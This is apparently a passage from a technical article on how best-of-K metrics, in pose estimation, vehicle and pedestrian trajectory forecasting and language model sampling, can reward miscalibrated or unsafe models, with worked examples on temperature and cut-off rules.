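Pierzchlewicz and colleagues tested the prediction on Human3.6M, a dataset of actors filmed performing 15 activities. They used an existing network that predicts one pose per image and, without changing the network, added normally distributed noise to its prediction to produce 200 poses. In one version they chose the amount of noise to minimise minMPJPE, and in the other to maximise the likelihood of the true poses.

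They also measured each model's calibration. For every joint, they took the median of the 200 predicted positions and compared the true position's distance from it with the predictions' distances. If a model is calibrated, the distance that covers the closest 80% of predictions also covers the true position in 80% of cases, and likewise for every other percentage. The calibration error is the average gap between these two percentages, written as a fraction. It is 0 for a perfectly calibrated model and 0.5 if the true position is always further from the median than every prediction.

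The comparison included two earlier systems, by Sharma and colleagues (2019) and Wehrbein and colleagues (2021), and a new model called cGNF, which Pierzchlewicz and colleagues trained for likelihood. Each model produced 200 poses per image.

| Model | minMPJPE (mm) | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Existing network, noise chosen for minMPJPE | 54.8 | 0.42 |
| Existing network, noise chosen for likelihood | 60.1 | 0.07 |
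| Sharma and colleagues | 46.7 | 0.36 |
| Wehrbein and colleagues | 44.3 | 0.18 |
| cGNF | 57.5 | 0.08 |
| cGNF with an extra loss for accuracy | 53.0 | 0.08 |
| Larger cGNF with the same extra loss | 48.5 | 0.23 |

The first two rows are the strongest evidence because those models differ only in their noise. Choosing the noise to minimise minMPJPE lowered that metric by 5.3 mm, or 9%, but made the calibration error six times as large. A benchmark based on minMPJPE would therefore rank the overconfident version higher. The original network, which makes a single prediction, had an error of 62.9 mm.

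The other rows compare models that differ in many ways and do not show a simple trade-off. The system by Wehrbein and colleagues is better than the one by Sharma and colleagues on both measures. The extra loss, which trains cGNF to place its central prediction near the true pose, lowered its minMPJPE without harming its calibration. When the researchers also made the network about ten times larger, minMPJPE continued to improve, but the calibration error rose from 0.08 to 0.23.

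For hidden joints, the better calibrated model also had the lower best-of-K error. The basic cGNF had an error of 47.0 mm and a calibration error of 0.07, compared with 51.1 mm and 0.26 for the system by Wehrbein and colleagues. A model can therefore have both a good minMPJPE and good calibration, but minMPJPE alone cannot show whether it does. Pierzchlewicz and colleagues propose using minMPJPE to compare only models that are well calibrated.

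### Can the right K make the metric fair?

As K grows, the best spread for a normal distribution rises from zero to more than the true value, so some K in between must come close to rewarding the true spread. A benchmark's organisers could in principle look for that K. But it would depend on the number of dimensions, the shape of the true distribution and the power r, and it would differ between inputs in one test set. For example, a car on an open highway might vary mainly in speed, while one at a junction could also turn. For full body poses, the required K could be far larger than any practical number of samples.

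When K is fixed in advance, the spread that scores best depends on K and the dimension of the outputs, and it is seldom the true spread. So if a developer widens or narrows the spread of a model's outputs and the score improves, the spread may have moved either closer to the true one or further from it.

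## What have best-of-K scores hidden on driving and pedestrian benchmarks?

Chen, Pourkeshavarz and Rasouli (2023), in *CRITERIA*, show two sets of predicted paths for the same car. Both sets have the same minFDE, but one contains inadmissible paths, which ignore the road layout or exceed the limits of normal driving. In another pair with equal minFDE, one set is more varied than the other. Chen and colleagues chose these examples as illustrations, but they also measured how often five forecasting models produce inadmissible paths.

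### Paths that break the rules of the road

Researchers already had ways to detect paths that leave the road. Drivable area compliance is the share of paths that stay within the area where cars can drive. It counts a path into oncoming traffic as valid because the opposite lane is also drivable. Drivable area occupancy measures how much of that area the paths cover, so a model can improve its score by predicting longer paths.

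Chen and colleagues call a path admissible only if it passes three tests:

- Every point of the path lies within the drivable area.
- Over the last three time steps, the path's direction is within 90 degrees of the direction of a lane it is in.
- The car's acceleration along the path is between −2 and 1.47 metres per second squared, a range they take from work on normal driving.

They also measure variety in route and speed. For route, they average the angle between every pair of paths. For speed, they compare how far each pair of paths travels per time step, after shortening any path that would require unrealistic acceleration.

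The table gives results on the Argoverse validation data. The third column is an older measure of variety, the distance between the two closest end points in a set. The last column gives extra weight to difficult cases.

| Model | minFDE (m) | Closest two end points (m) | Paths within the drivable area | Admissible paths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TNT | 1.73 | 10.83 | 99.1% | 86.1% |
| LaneGCN | 1.08 | 3.79 | 99.2% | 83.0% |
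| MMTransformer | 1.08 | 4.51 | 99.0% | 82.1% |
| FTGN | 1.08 | 2.51 | 99.1% | 81.6% |
| HiVT | 0.96 | 0.40 | 99.2% | 81.2% |

HiVT has the lowest minFDE and, by a tiny margin, the best drivable area compliance. It also has the smallest share of admissible paths and the least variety on every measure Chen and colleagues report. TNT has the worst minFDE and the largest share of admissible paths, probably because it ties its end points to lane centre lines.

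An average over the whole dataset also hides where the failures occur. When Chen and colleagues divided the cases by difficulty, road type, and path length, HiVT had the largest share of admissible paths in all four easy groups, up to 98.5%. For hard turns with long paths, it had the smallest share of the five models, 70.6%. This group contains only 1,124 of the 39,472 cases (about 3%), so it has little effect on an ordinary average.

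Because admissibility is a test of normal driving, a path can fail it without being a bad forecast. A driver who brakes hard for a child slows down by much more than 2 metres per second squared, so a correct forecast of that braking would fail the third test. The published breakdown by test gives HiVT a pass rate of 55% for lane direction, which is inconsistent with 81% of its paths passing all three tests.

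### Scoring all the samples

*Social-Implicit* proposed two metrics that use all of a model's samples. The first is the average Mahalanobis distance (AMD). To calculate it, the evaluator fits a mixture of normal distributions to the predicted positions at each time step, then measures the distance from the mixture's centre to the true position in units of the samples' spread. If the true position is 1 metre from the centre, the distance is 2 when the samples' standard deviation is 0.5 metres and 10 when it is 0.1 metres.

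A model could get a low AMD by scattering its samples over a huge area. The second metric, the average maximum eigenvalue (AMV), therefore measures the variance of the samples in the direction in which they vary most. Lower values are better for both metrics. (Chen and colleagues use the abbreviation AMV for their measure of differences in speed, which is unrelated.)

The paper compares five models on recordings of pedestrians:

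| Model | Best-of-20 ADE (m) | AMD | AMV (m²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExpertTraj | 0.17 | 38.4 | 0.004 |
| Trajectron++ | 0.19 | 1.84 | 0.183 |
| Social-Implicit | 0.33 | 1.63 | 0.174 |
| Social-STGCNN | 0.44 | 2.39 | 0.104 |
| Social GAN | 0.58 | 2.47 | 0.361 |

ExpertTraj has the best ADE and by far the worst AMD. Its AMV corresponds to a standard deviation of about 6 centimetres, and the true position was on average 38 times the spread away from the centre of its predictions, so it is extremely overconfident. Trajectron++'s ADE is only 2 centimetres higher, but its AMD is about a twentieth of ExpertTraj's.

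The figures for ExpertTraj are less reliable than the others. Its AMD and AMV cover only three of the five scenes, while its ADE covers all five and comes from the paper that introduced the model.

The new ranking also depends on how the metrics are combined. *Social-Implicit* averages AMD and AMV, which puts its own model first with 0.90, ahead of Trajectron++ with 1.01. But AMD has no unit and AMV is in square metres. Measuring positions in centimetres would make AMV 10,000 times larger, and AMV would then decide the ranking almost alone. Trajectron++ ranks first on a score based on the likelihood of the true positions, although *Social-Implicit* argues that this score favours models whose outputs are already mixtures of normal distributions.

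In another test, the researchers moved all of a model's samples by 1 or 10 centimetres, which changed the AMD but hardly changed the best-of-K errors. This shows that AMD is more sensitive to the position of the whole distribution, but a 10-centimetre shift would seldom matter for a car or a pedestrian. The result for ExpertTraj is more serious because a planner that relied on its samples would treat the pedestrian's actual path as practically impossible.

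### Random turns added to a trivial model

The pedestrian benchmarks also show how much unlearned variation can improve a model's score. *What the Constant Velocity Model Can Teach Us About Pedestrian Motion Prediction* (Schöller, Aravantinos and colleagues, 2019) tested a method that assumes everyone keeps walking in the same direction and at the same speed as in their last recorded step. For forecasts 4.8 seconds ahead, averaged over five scenes, this method had an ADE of 0.39 metres with a single prediction, compared with 0.44 metres for the best single-prediction neural network.

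To compare the method with models that report the best of 20 samples, Schöller and colleagues produced 20 paths by rotating the straight path by random angles. They drew the angles for every pedestrian from the same normal distribution, with a standard deviation of 25 degrees.

| Method | Predictions | ADE (m) | FDE (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant velocity | 1 | 0.39 | 0.83 |
| Constant velocity with random turns | 20 | 0.28 | 0.56 |
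| Social GAN | 20 | 0.32 | 0.60 |
| SoPhie | 20 | 0.54 | 1.15 |

The random turns lowered the ADE by 28% and the FDE by about a third, enough to beat both neural networks on average. Social GAN still had the lower ADE in three of the five scenes.

The random angles contain no information about any particular pedestrian. At a typical walking speed of 1.2 metres per second, a turn of 25 degrees moves the end of the path by about 2.5 metres, and roughly a third of the samples turn more sharply. Some of these paths may lead through a wall or into traffic, but the best-of-20 score does not measure this.

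Adding some variation is reasonable, since people change direction and a single straight path cannot represent this. But the best-of-20 score does not show whether 25 degrees is the right amount, or whether some pedestrians are more likely to turn than others.

Zabolotnii, Muhammad and Muhammad (2024), in *Pedestrian motion prediction evaluation for urban autonomous driving*, later compared four neural networks with the constant-velocity method on just over four hours of sensor recordings from a self-driving car in Tartu, Estonia. They replayed the recordings through the car's software and recalculated the error every 0.4 seconds as new positions arrived. The table gives the best prediction's average displacement error in metres.

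| Model | 1 prediction | 5 predictions | 10 predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant velocity | 1.61 | – | – |
| PECNet | 1.75 | 1.64 | 1.56 |
| SGNet | 1.85 | 1.39 | 1.30 |
| GATraj | 1.87 | 1.13 | 0.92 |
| MUSE-VAE | 2.59 | 1.91 | – |

With one prediction each, no network beats the constant-velocity method. If the networks get five predictions and the constant-velocity method still gets one, two networks beat it, and with ten predictions three do. The best network also changes, from PECNet with one prediction to GATraj with five or ten.

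The networks were at a disadvantage because their developers had trained them on other datasets, but only the number of predictions changed their order. Zabolotnii and colleagues also warn that, with more predictions, a single unlikely predicted path across the road can make the car brake unnecessarily.

### Two sets of predictions from one model

Random turns improved the constant-velocity method's score, but HiVT has the best minFDE in its comparison even though its predicted end points lie close together. Knoche and colleagues explain why minFDE can favour such clusters on driving benchmarks, where systems choose six paths to report. A prediction that ends even slightly closer to the truth than the others always lowers minFDE, so placing several predictions in the most likely area can improve the score. Under the miss rate, a second prediction in an area that is already covered adds nothing,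 so the system does better to place it elsewhere.

For example, suppose that a car will almost certainly continue straight and end up somewhere on a 12-metre stretch of road, with every point equally likely. There is also a 0.3% chance that it will turn off and end up 20 metres from the nearest prediction on that stretch. A system can place all six predictions evenly along the stretch, or place five there and one at the end of the turn:

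| Chosen set | minFDE (m) | Miss rate with a 2-metre limit |
|---|---|---|
| Six straight on | 0.56 | 0.3% |
| Five straight on, one turning | 0.60 | 0% |

The set that ignores the turn has the better minFDE, because a sixth prediction on the stretch reduces the usual error from 0.6 to 0.5 metres. In this example, covering the turn improves minFDE only if the turn's probability is above about 0.5%. Under the miss rate, three predictions are enough to cover the whole stretch, so the system can also cover the turn without adding misses on the stretch.

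Soft mAP, Waymo's main metric, also favours spread-out predictions. It counts only the most confident prediction within a window around the true end point as correct and ignores any others there.

Under a best-of-K metric, six different end points usually score better than six copies of one, but the best distance between them depends on how the metric measures error. The miss rate, for example, is a best-of-K metric with an error of 0 inside its distance limit and 1 outside it. For independent samples, the best spread also depends on K and the number of dimensions.

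Because Knoche and colleagues keep a model's distribution separate from the paths it reports, they can choose a different set of six paths for each metric. They first sample 3,000 end points from the distribution. For minFDE, they look for the six predictions with the lowest average error over these points. For soft mAP and the miss rate, they treat each point as a possible true end point and draw the benchmark's window around it. They pick the point that lies in the most windows, remove those windows, and repeat until they have six points. Each chosen point's confidence is the share of windows removed when it was picked.

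They tested this on Waymo's benchmark with a network called DONUT-NLL. The last row of the table gives the best result for each metric among the other systems they compared, none of which uses laser scans or extra training data.

| Predictions | Soft mAP (higher is better) | Miss rate | minFDE (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DONUT-NLL, chosen for soft mAP and miss rate | 0.502 | 9.0% | 1.33 |
| DONUT-NLL, chosen for minFDE | 0.165 | 12.0% | 1.03 |
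| Best of the other systems | 0.480 | 10.8% | 1.05 |

The same trained network produced both sets of six predictions. The set chosen for soft mAP has the best soft mAP in the comparison and the worst minFDE. The set chosen for minFDE has the best minFDE, but its soft mAP is less than half that of any other system. A difference in either score may therefore come from how the six predictions were chosen, even if the underlying forecasts are equally good.

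The set of six paths with the best minFDE in the table may not be possible to drive. Waymo scores predictions at 3, 5 and 8 seconds. Knoche and colleagues choose the positions for each time separately, combine them into paths and leave the unscored steps in between undefined. A car might have to jump between positions to follow the resulting paths. Knoche and colleagues acknowledge that the paths are generally not continuous and intend them only for evaluation.

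The usual scores can also favour the model with the worse distribution. Knoche and colleagues trained one version of the network by correcting only the path closest to the truth, and another to give a high likelihood to the true position at each time step. When they scored each version's own six paths on the validation data, the closest-path version had the lower minFDE, 1.05 metres against 1.22. When they instead chose six end points from each version's distribution, the likelihood version had the lower error, 1.02 metres against 1.08.

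This procedure raised the minFDE of another network, QCNet, from 1.34 to 2.96 metres in one version. Knoche and colleagues attribute the increase to a fault in QCNet's predicted distribution. QCNet aligns its uncertainty with the car's last recorded heading, which is the wrong direction on a curve, and compensates by making the uncertainty too wide. The minFDE of QCNet's own six paths had not revealed this fault.

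These results apply only to Waymo's data, and early experiments on Argoverse 2 suggested that the version trained for likelihood was prone to overfitting. In mid-2026, the main scores of both benchmarks still compared the six predictions with a single recorded path, so a predicted path that leaves the road adds almost no penalty if its confidence is close to zero.

### From prediction errors to driving

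Two equally large errors can also have different consequences for the car that relies on the forecast. *Injecting Planning-Awareness into Prediction and Detection Evaluation* (Ivanovic and Pavone, 2021) gives the example of a human driver about to turn right next to a self-driving car. Two predictions of the driver's path have the same error, but one makes the self-driving car take evasive action and the other leaves its plan unchanged. The example concerns single predictions, so averaging the errors of all K outputs would not solve this problem.

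Ivanovic and Pavone also simulated a vehicle that has to avoid another one coming towards it. Two predictions of the oncoming vehicle's path had the same ADE, 0.075, and the same FDE, 0.15, but one veered into the first vehicle's way and the other veered away from it. To tell them apart, they estimated a cost function from recorded driving, which gives high costs to collisions and detours, and calculated how sensitive this cost was to small changes in the predicted positions. The sensitivity was 0.90 for the path that veered into the first vehicle's way, 0.21 for the one that veered away and 0.57 for the true path.

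Ivanovic and Pavone's adjusted metric multiplies a prediction's error by 1 plus the amount by which its response exceeds that of the true path. This gives a factor of 1.33 for the path that veers into the way and 1 for the other. (The paper reports a difference of 25%, although these numbers imply 33%.) The adjustment penalises false alarms but not missed dangers. If an oncoming vehicle is wrongly predicted to turn away, the planner may stay on course for a collision, yet the formula doesn't increase the penalty for that error. Their method allows other weightings, and a safety evaluation would need one that also penalises missed dangers.

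A more direct test is to let a planner drive with the forecasts and record what happens. Da, Isele and colleagues (2026) did this in simulation in *Measuring What Matters*, using 9,059 recorded driving scenarios. Three forecasting networks each supplied six paths per road user to the same planner. The researchers then correlated forecasting errors with a measure of driving performance that combined collisions, comfort and travel time.

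Lower errors were associated with slightly worse driving. If a lower minFDE counts as a better score, its correlation with overall performance was between −0.34 and −0.41 for the three networks. Its correlation with collisions was between 0.01 and 0.02, so minFDE was practically useless for predicting which scenarios ended in a crash. The other displacement errors gave similar results.

This does not mean that a car would drive better with a less accurate forecaster. Da and colleagues calculated each correlation across scenarios for one network at a time, and scenarios differ in more than forecast quality. In a traffic jam, for example, other cars barely move, so forecast errors are small, but the trip is slow. To test whether a benchmark can be used to pick the right forecaster, researchers would have to compare many forecasters in the same scenarios.

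Variety did not reliably predict good driving either. The correlation between overall performance and the area covered by the predicted paths was −0.59 for two of the networks and 0.61 for the third. Da and colleagues propose a score that gives more weight to variety in dangerous scenarios and to accuracy in simple ones. Its correlation with overall performance was positive for all three networks, but only between 0.18 and 0.27, so it accounts for at most 7% of the variation in driving performance.

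## How does sampling temperature change a best-of-K score?

A developer can raise or lower a model's best-of-K score without retraining by changing the sampling temperature, which controls how widely the outputs vary. In simple cases, a short calculation gives the temperature with the best score.

### The best temperature for a calibrated model

Take an event that happens with probability q, and a calibrated model that generates it with the same probability at T = 1. With only two outcomes, a temperature of T raises the model's odds to the power 1/T:

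p/(1 − p) = (q/(1 − q))^(1/T)

The lowest expected best-of-K error requires odds of (q/(1 − q))^(1/(K−1)), so the best temperature is exactly

T = K − 1

The formula does not contain q, so the same temperature is best for common and rare events alike. With two outputs it is 1, which leaves the model calibrated, and with the usual six it is 5. With a single output, the best score comes from a temperature of zero. For an event with a true probability of 1%, the expected errors are:

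| T | Probability of the event in one output | K = 1 | K = 2 | K = 6 | K = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.01% | 0.010 | 0.0100 | 0.0100 | 0.0100 |
| 1 | 1% | 0.020 | 0.0099 | 0.0094 | 0.0082 |
| 2 | 9.1% | 0.099 | 0.0165 | 0.0056 | 0.0015 |
| 5 | 28.5% | 0.289 | 0.0856 | 0.0019 | 0.00001 |
| 19 | 44.0% | 0.441 | 0.1947 | 0.0075 | 0.0000002 |

At T = 19, the best setting for 20 outputs, a single output is wrong 44% of the time.

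The rule is exact only for two outcomes. If three outcomes have true probabilities of 50%, 25% and 25%, the best temperature is 0.63 at K = 2, 1.15 at K = 3 and 2.7 at K = 6.

For continuous outputs and a very large K, the best-scoring density is the true one raised to the power d/(d + r), where d is the number of dimensions and r is the power to which the metric raises the distance. A temperature of T raises the density to the power 1/T, so the best temperature is

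T = 1 + r/d

For plain distance, the best temperature is 2 on a line, 1.5 in a plane and 1.02 in 45 dimensions. The formula does not include K because it describes the limit of many samples. With few samples, the best temperature can be far below 1. For a one-dimensional normal distribution and squared distance, it is about 0.3 at K = 2 and approaches 3 as K grows.

### Temperature applied token by token

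Both formulas assume that temperature acts on the probability of the whole output. Language model software instead applies it to each token in turn, which produces a different distribution. *Reasoning with Sampling*, a 2025 paper on making models favour their likelier answers, proves this, and *Depth-Entropy Guided Sampling for Training-Free LLM Reasoning* (2026) gives a short version of the argument. If an output x has L tokens and a probability of p(x) at T = 1, its new probability is

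whole output: p(x)^(1/T) / Z

token by token: p(x)^(1/T) / (Z_1 · Z_2 · … · Z_L)

Z is one constant that makes the probabilities of all outputs add up to 1. Each Z_t makes the probabilities at one step add up to 1 and depends on the tokens before that step, so the product of the Z_t values differs from one output to another.

*Sharpen Without Search* (2026) illustrates the difference with outputs of two tokens, each either a or b. The first token is a with a probability of 60%. After an a, the second token is a again 90% of the time, while after a b the two tokens are equally likely. The paper works through T = 0.5, and the same calculation gives the figures for T = 2:

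| Output | T = 1 | T = 0.5, whole output | T = 0.5, by token | T = 2, whole output | T = 2, by token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| aa | 54% | 77.7% | 68.4% | 39.2% | 41.3% |
| ab | 6% | 1.0% | 0.8% | 13.1% | 13.8% |
| ba | 20% | 10.7% | 15.4% | 23.9% | 22.5% |
| bb | 20% | 10.7% | 15.4% | 23.9% | 22.5% |

At the first step, token-by-token temperature uses only the 60% and 40% probabilities. It doesn't account for the even split after b, which keeps the probability of each output starting with b low. According to *Scalable Power Sampling* (2026), the gap between the two methods depends on how likely the possible continuations are, and it disappears at the last token, which has no continuation. A developer therefore can't get the best score for a long text by setting the software's temperature to K − 1 or 1 + r/d.

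Small changes at each token also add up over a long output. Suppose only one token is correct at each step, and the model gives it a probability of 99.9% at temperature 1. If one wrong token has the other 0.1%, a temperature of 2 raises its probability to 3.1%. The chance of 100 correct tokens in a row then falls from 90% to 4%. If 50,000 wrong tokens share the 0.1% equally, the same temperature raises their combined probability to 88%, and most outputs go wrong at the first token.

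Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, measured how this effect grows with length. They trained small models on data containing copies of a mathematics test, so that the models could recite its solutions. For the largest model, trained with 316 copies, raising the temperature from 0 to 1 reduced accuracy by about 45% on solutions of up to 100 tokens and by almost 100% on solutions of 400 tokens. Recitation is an extreme case because the model has to follow one memorised text, whereas a model that can solve a problem may have many correct ways to write the solution.

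Short answers can be much less sensitive to temperature. In *Reliability Under Randomness*, Grover (2025) gave three models arithmetic problems and asked for only the final number. Between T = 0 and T = 1, accuracy hardly changed for two models trained to follow instructions (30.4% to 30.3%, and 11.7% to 12.1%). The accuracy of a third model, without this training, fell from 5.8% to 3.8%. It also wrote longer answers than requested, which created more chances for error.

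### Code generation

The best sampling temperature can rise with K. The standard example comes from the 2021 paper that introduced Codex, OpenAI's code-writing model, and popularised pass@k. For one model, the best temperature was about 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100. *When Does the Best Sampling Temperature Rise with the Budget?* (Jeong, 2026) cites these figures and several later studies with the same pattern. One of them, *Optimizing Temperature for Language Models with Multi-Sample Inference* (2025), found it both for choosing the best of several answers and for taking a majority vote.

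On a single task, pass@k rises whenever one program becomes more likely to pass, so the temperature that is best for one attempt is also best for any larger k. Jeong credits this observation to earlier work and concludes that the best temperature for a benchmark can change with k only because its tasks respond differently to temperature. The usual explanation for such a change, that more attempts reward more variety, cannot be true of a single task.

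The best temperature for a benchmark can be K − 1 even when it isn't the best for any single task. Suppose that every task has two possible answers, that the model gives its preferred answer a probability of 99%, and that this answer is wrong on 1% of tasks. The best temperature for a task is as low as possible if the preferred answer is right, and as high as possible if it is wrong. But the average failure rate over all tasks has the same formula as the best-of-K error for an event with a probability of 1%, so it is lowest at a temperature of K − 1.

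In Jeong's main example, half the tasks are easy and half are hard. For temperatures t between 0 and 1, one attempt succeeds with probability 0.60 − 0.30t on easy tasks and 0.25 + 0.15t on hard ones. The best temperature is 0 for one or two attempts, 0.32 for three, 0.54 for five and 0.67 for ten. Raising the temperature from 0 to 0.67 increases pass@10 from 97.2% to 99.0% but lowers pass@1 from 42.5% to 37.5%. With ten attempts, the model solves nearly all the easy tasks anyway, so improvements on the hard ones matter more.

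The best temperature can also fall as k grows. In another of Jeong's examples, only a fifth of the tasks are easy, and a higher temperature helps the hard ones so much that the best setting for a single attempt is 1. The best setting falls to 0.72 for three attempts and approaches 0.42 as k grows. Jeong proves that this cannot happen if a higher temperature always helps low-success tasks proportionally more (or harms them less) than high-success ones, and if the benchmark score has a single peak across temperatures for each k. The paper is purely mathematical and does not test whether real models meet these conditions.

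In *One Temperature to Rule Them All?*, Orly, Shem-Ur and Oz (2026) tested four language models on programming, mathematics, and questions about what characters in a story believe. For each question, they typically drew 1,500 answers at each of 16 to 38 temperatures between 0.075 and 4.2. Almost every question had a single best temperature, and the success rate fell as the temperature moved away from it. For some questions the best temperature was zero, because the model's most likely answer was already right. For others, the model needed some randomness to move away from a wrong answer.

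Orly and colleagues then calculated the best way to divide K attempts among several temperatures. At some values of K, this mixture had a success rate about 10% higher than any one fixed temperature. But most of the advantage disappeared when they chose the single temperature separately for each K. In a simplified case with two questions, they show that dividing the attempts helps only if each question's own best temperature more than doubles its success rate compared with a compromise temperature used for both.

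The best temperature for a best-of-K score depends mainly on the questions that the model answers correctly about once in K attempts, because an extra attempt is most valuable on those. After 100 attempts, the model will almost certainly have solved a question with a success rate of 50% and failed one with a success rate of one in a million. A developer who tunes the temperature for pass@100 is therefore mainly tuning it for questions that the model gets right about 1% of the time. That temperature may be poor for questions that the model usually answers correctly.

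### Cut-off rules

Because high temperatures give so much probability to unlikely tokens, developers often remove some of these tokens before sampling. Roush, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Context Generation Is a Sampling Problem (When You Turn Up the Heat)*, compared several rules for doing this on 29 models with openly available weights. Four of the rules are:

- Top-k keeps a fixed number of the most likely tokens.
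- Top-p adds tokens in order of probability until they reach a fixed share of the total, such as 90%.
- Min-p keeps every token whose probability is at least a fixed fraction of the most likely token's probability.
- Top-nσ keeps every token whose raw score is within n standard deviations of the highest score.

In the first part of the table, Roush and colleagues report the median number of tokens that each rule kept per step when ten models wrote long texts. The last two columns give the share of 100 real software bugs from the SWE-bench Verified benchmark that one model, Qwen3.5-9B, fixed by issuing a long series of commands.

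| Rule | Tokens kept, T = 1 | Tokens kept, T = 2 | Problems solved, T = 1 | Problems solved, T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cut-off | all | all | 34% | 0% |
| Top-k (50 tokens) | about 50 | about 50 | 37% | 0% |
| Top-p (90%) | 2 | about 90,000 | 36% | 0% |
| Min-p (one tenth) | 1 | 14 | 35% | 16% |
| Top-nσ (n = 1) | 1 | 1 | 36% | 51% |

At T = 1, the choice of truncation rule made no significant difference. At T = 2, top-p had to include most of the vocabulary to reach 90% of the flattened distribution, and the resulting commands contained so many errors that the computer could not read them. Top-k limits the number of tokens but still keeps about 50 when one token has nearly all the probability. Top-nσ keeps the same tokens at any temperature because temperature divides the scores' standard deviation and their distances from the highest score by the same factor.

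The contrast was even larger for a bigger model, Qwen3.5-27B, which at T = 2 solved 62% of 100 new problems with top-nσ and none with top-p. Gemma-4-31B was an exception, solving between 49% and 55% of the new problems with every rule at T = 1.5, the highest temperature in its test. Roush and colleagues suspect that a limit on the model's raw scores keeps its probabilities concentrated at high temperatures, but they did not test this separately.

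The effect of temperature also depends on whether the software applies it before or after the cut-off. Three widely used software packages apply temperature first, while another, llama.cpp, applies the cut-off first by default. In the earlier example, a model has three possible outputs at 90%, 9% and 1%. If the cut-off comes first, a top-p rule that keeps 95% of the probability removes the rarest output, because the other two already hold 99%. If a temperature of 2 is applied first, those two hold only 92.6%, so the rule keeps the rarest output, which then appears 7.4% of the time. In one of Roush and colleagues' tests, on long structured documents, two models with a top-p of 95% and a temperature of 1.5 scored 1% with temperature first and 25% with the cut-off first.

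These experiments measure success on individual attempts, so they do not show which rule would be best for pass@100. Top-nσ usually leaves only one token to choose from, even at T = 2, so its outputs may be too similar for extra attempts to help much. A developer who wants variety might do better with a looser rule and a lower temperature.

In these results, single attempts were more accurate at a moderate temperature than at the lowest possible one. Six models that write out long chains of reasoning solved 30.6% of competition mathematics problems at T = 0 and 42.4% at T = 0.6 with a top-p of 95%. At T = 0, more than half of their reasoning ended in repetitive loops. With the same top-p, accuracy fell to 27.4% at T = 1.3.

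### Traffic simulation

Traffic simulation models also use temperature, and their developers often report best-of-K errors alongside collision and off-road rates. *Symphony* (2022) classifies its version of minADE as a measure of diversity, and collisions and time off the road as measures of realism. A higher temperature can improve minADE while increasing collisions and time off the road.

Suppose that cars' sideways positions on a road follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 metre, and that the road's edges are 3 metres from the centre. A calibrated model puts 0.27% of its samples off the road. If K is large and the error is the unsquared distance in this one dimension, the best-of-K error is lowest at a sampling temperature of T = 2. At that temperature, 3.4% of the samples are off the road, almost 13 times as many as with the calibrated model.

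The preferred temperature has changed when the other measures did. *Trajeglish* (2023), which generates traffic one token at a time, originally used a temperature of 1.5 on Waymo's simulation benchmark. In December 2023, Waymo corrected how the benchmark detects collisions and cars leaving the road. The researchers then retuned their settings and found that a temperature of 1.0 with no cut-off worked best. They found this more intuitive because the benchmark is meant to reward simulations that match the distribution of recorded traffic. *CtRL-Sim* (2024) also compared temperatures of 1.0 and 1.5 on accuracy, realism, collisions and leaving the road, and found that 1.0 gave better results overall.

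Other kinds of model have different sampling settings. *Proposal-Conditioned Latent Diffusion for Closed-Loop Traffic Scenario Generation* (2026) describes a model that starts from random noise and refines it into traffic over several steps. Its developers varied the number of steps without changing the model, and measured the effect on speed, accuracy, collisions and cars leaving the road.

### Comparing two models

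In the pedestrian tests in Tartu, the best network changed with the number of predictions. At a fixed K, a change in temperature can also reverse the order of two models. Take the event with a probability of 1% again, and compare the calibrated model with an overconfident one whose odds are the square of the true odds. At T = 1, the overconfident model produces the event only once in about 10,000 outputs. Their expected best-of-six errors are:

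| T | Calibrated model | Overconfident model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0094 | 0.0100 |
| 5 | 0.0019 | 0.0041 |
| 10 | 0.0039 | 0.0019 |

The calibrated model has the lower error at T = 5, but the overconfident model has the lower error at T = 10. If the developers tune the temperature separately for each model, both reach exactly the same lowest error, and readers can no longer tell from the score that one of them had the wrong probabilities.

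A real comparison can depend on temperature just as strongly. Schaeffer and colleagues compared models that had trained on 1,000 copies of the test with models that had never seen it. At T = 0, the models trained on the test scored far higher. At T = 1, their scores were up to 40 times lower and they no longer had an advantage.

Two best-of-K scores are therefore comparable only if both are reported with the value of K, the temperature, every cut-off rule and the order in which the software applies them. Roush and colleagues also recommend reporting how many tokens a rule keeps, since the same setting can keep two tokens or 90,000. These settings can differ even within one paper. *Optimizing Temperature for Language Models with Multi-Sample Inference* used a top-k of 20 for mathematics and no cut-off for programming.

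Researchers sometimes choose the best temperature separately for each k and join the results into one curve, as the Codex paper did. In Jeong's example, this curve would show a pass@1 of 42.5% and a pass@10 of 99.0%, though no single temperature achieves both. The curve gives the best attainable score for each number of attempts, which is useful to a developer who will generate exactly that many programs and test them all. But a deployed system that shows each user one output at T = 0.67 has a success rate of 37.5%.

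## What can a good best-of-K score say about a model's worst outputs?

An evaluator can learn almost nothing about a model's worst outputs from a good best-of-K score. A model that produces a severe output one time in ten can score nearly the same as a model that never does, and can score better if it draws one more output per input. In some systems, a forecast of something dangerous does no harm by itself, and some systems deliver only one carefully chosen output. Defenders of the metric can point to these facts, but neither makes the score evidence about severe outputs.

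### Replacing outputs at random

A model's best-of-six error hardly changes if the worst tenth of its outputs become far worse. It changes only slightly more if outputs with severe errors replace a random tenth, including some good ones.

Take a model whose errors range evenly from 0 to 1. With K independent outputs, its expected best-of-K error is 1/(K + 1), or 0.143 at K = 6. Now replace a random fraction e of its outputs with severe ones, each with an error of M, which is larger than 1. The probability that a single output has an error of at most t, for t between 0 and 1, falls from t to (1 − e)t. The expected best-of-K error becomes

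(1 − e^(K+1)) / ((K + 1)(1 − e)) + (M − 1)·e^K

The size of the severe errors, M, appears only in the last term, where it is multiplied by the probability that all K outputs have severe errors. With e = 10% and K = 6, that probability is one in a million, so the score is close to 1/((K + 1)(1 − e)) unless M is enormous.

The table uses severe errors of 100. The last column gives the smallest K at which the model matches or beats the clean model's best-of-six score.

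| Severe outputs | Average error | Best-of-six error | K needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.1429 | 6 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.51 | 0.1429 | 7 |
| 1 in 100 | 1.50 | 0.1443 | 7 |
| 1 in 10 | 10.45 | 0.1588 | 7 |
| 1 in 5 | 20.40 | 0.1849 | 8 |

When a tenth of the outputs are severe, the average error is 21 times that of the clean model, but the best-of-six error rises only from 0.143 to 0.159. Taking the best of seven outputs lowers the error to 0.139, which is below the clean model's best-of-six error. A user who receives one output still gets a severe one 10% of the time, and 52% of sets of seven contain at least one.

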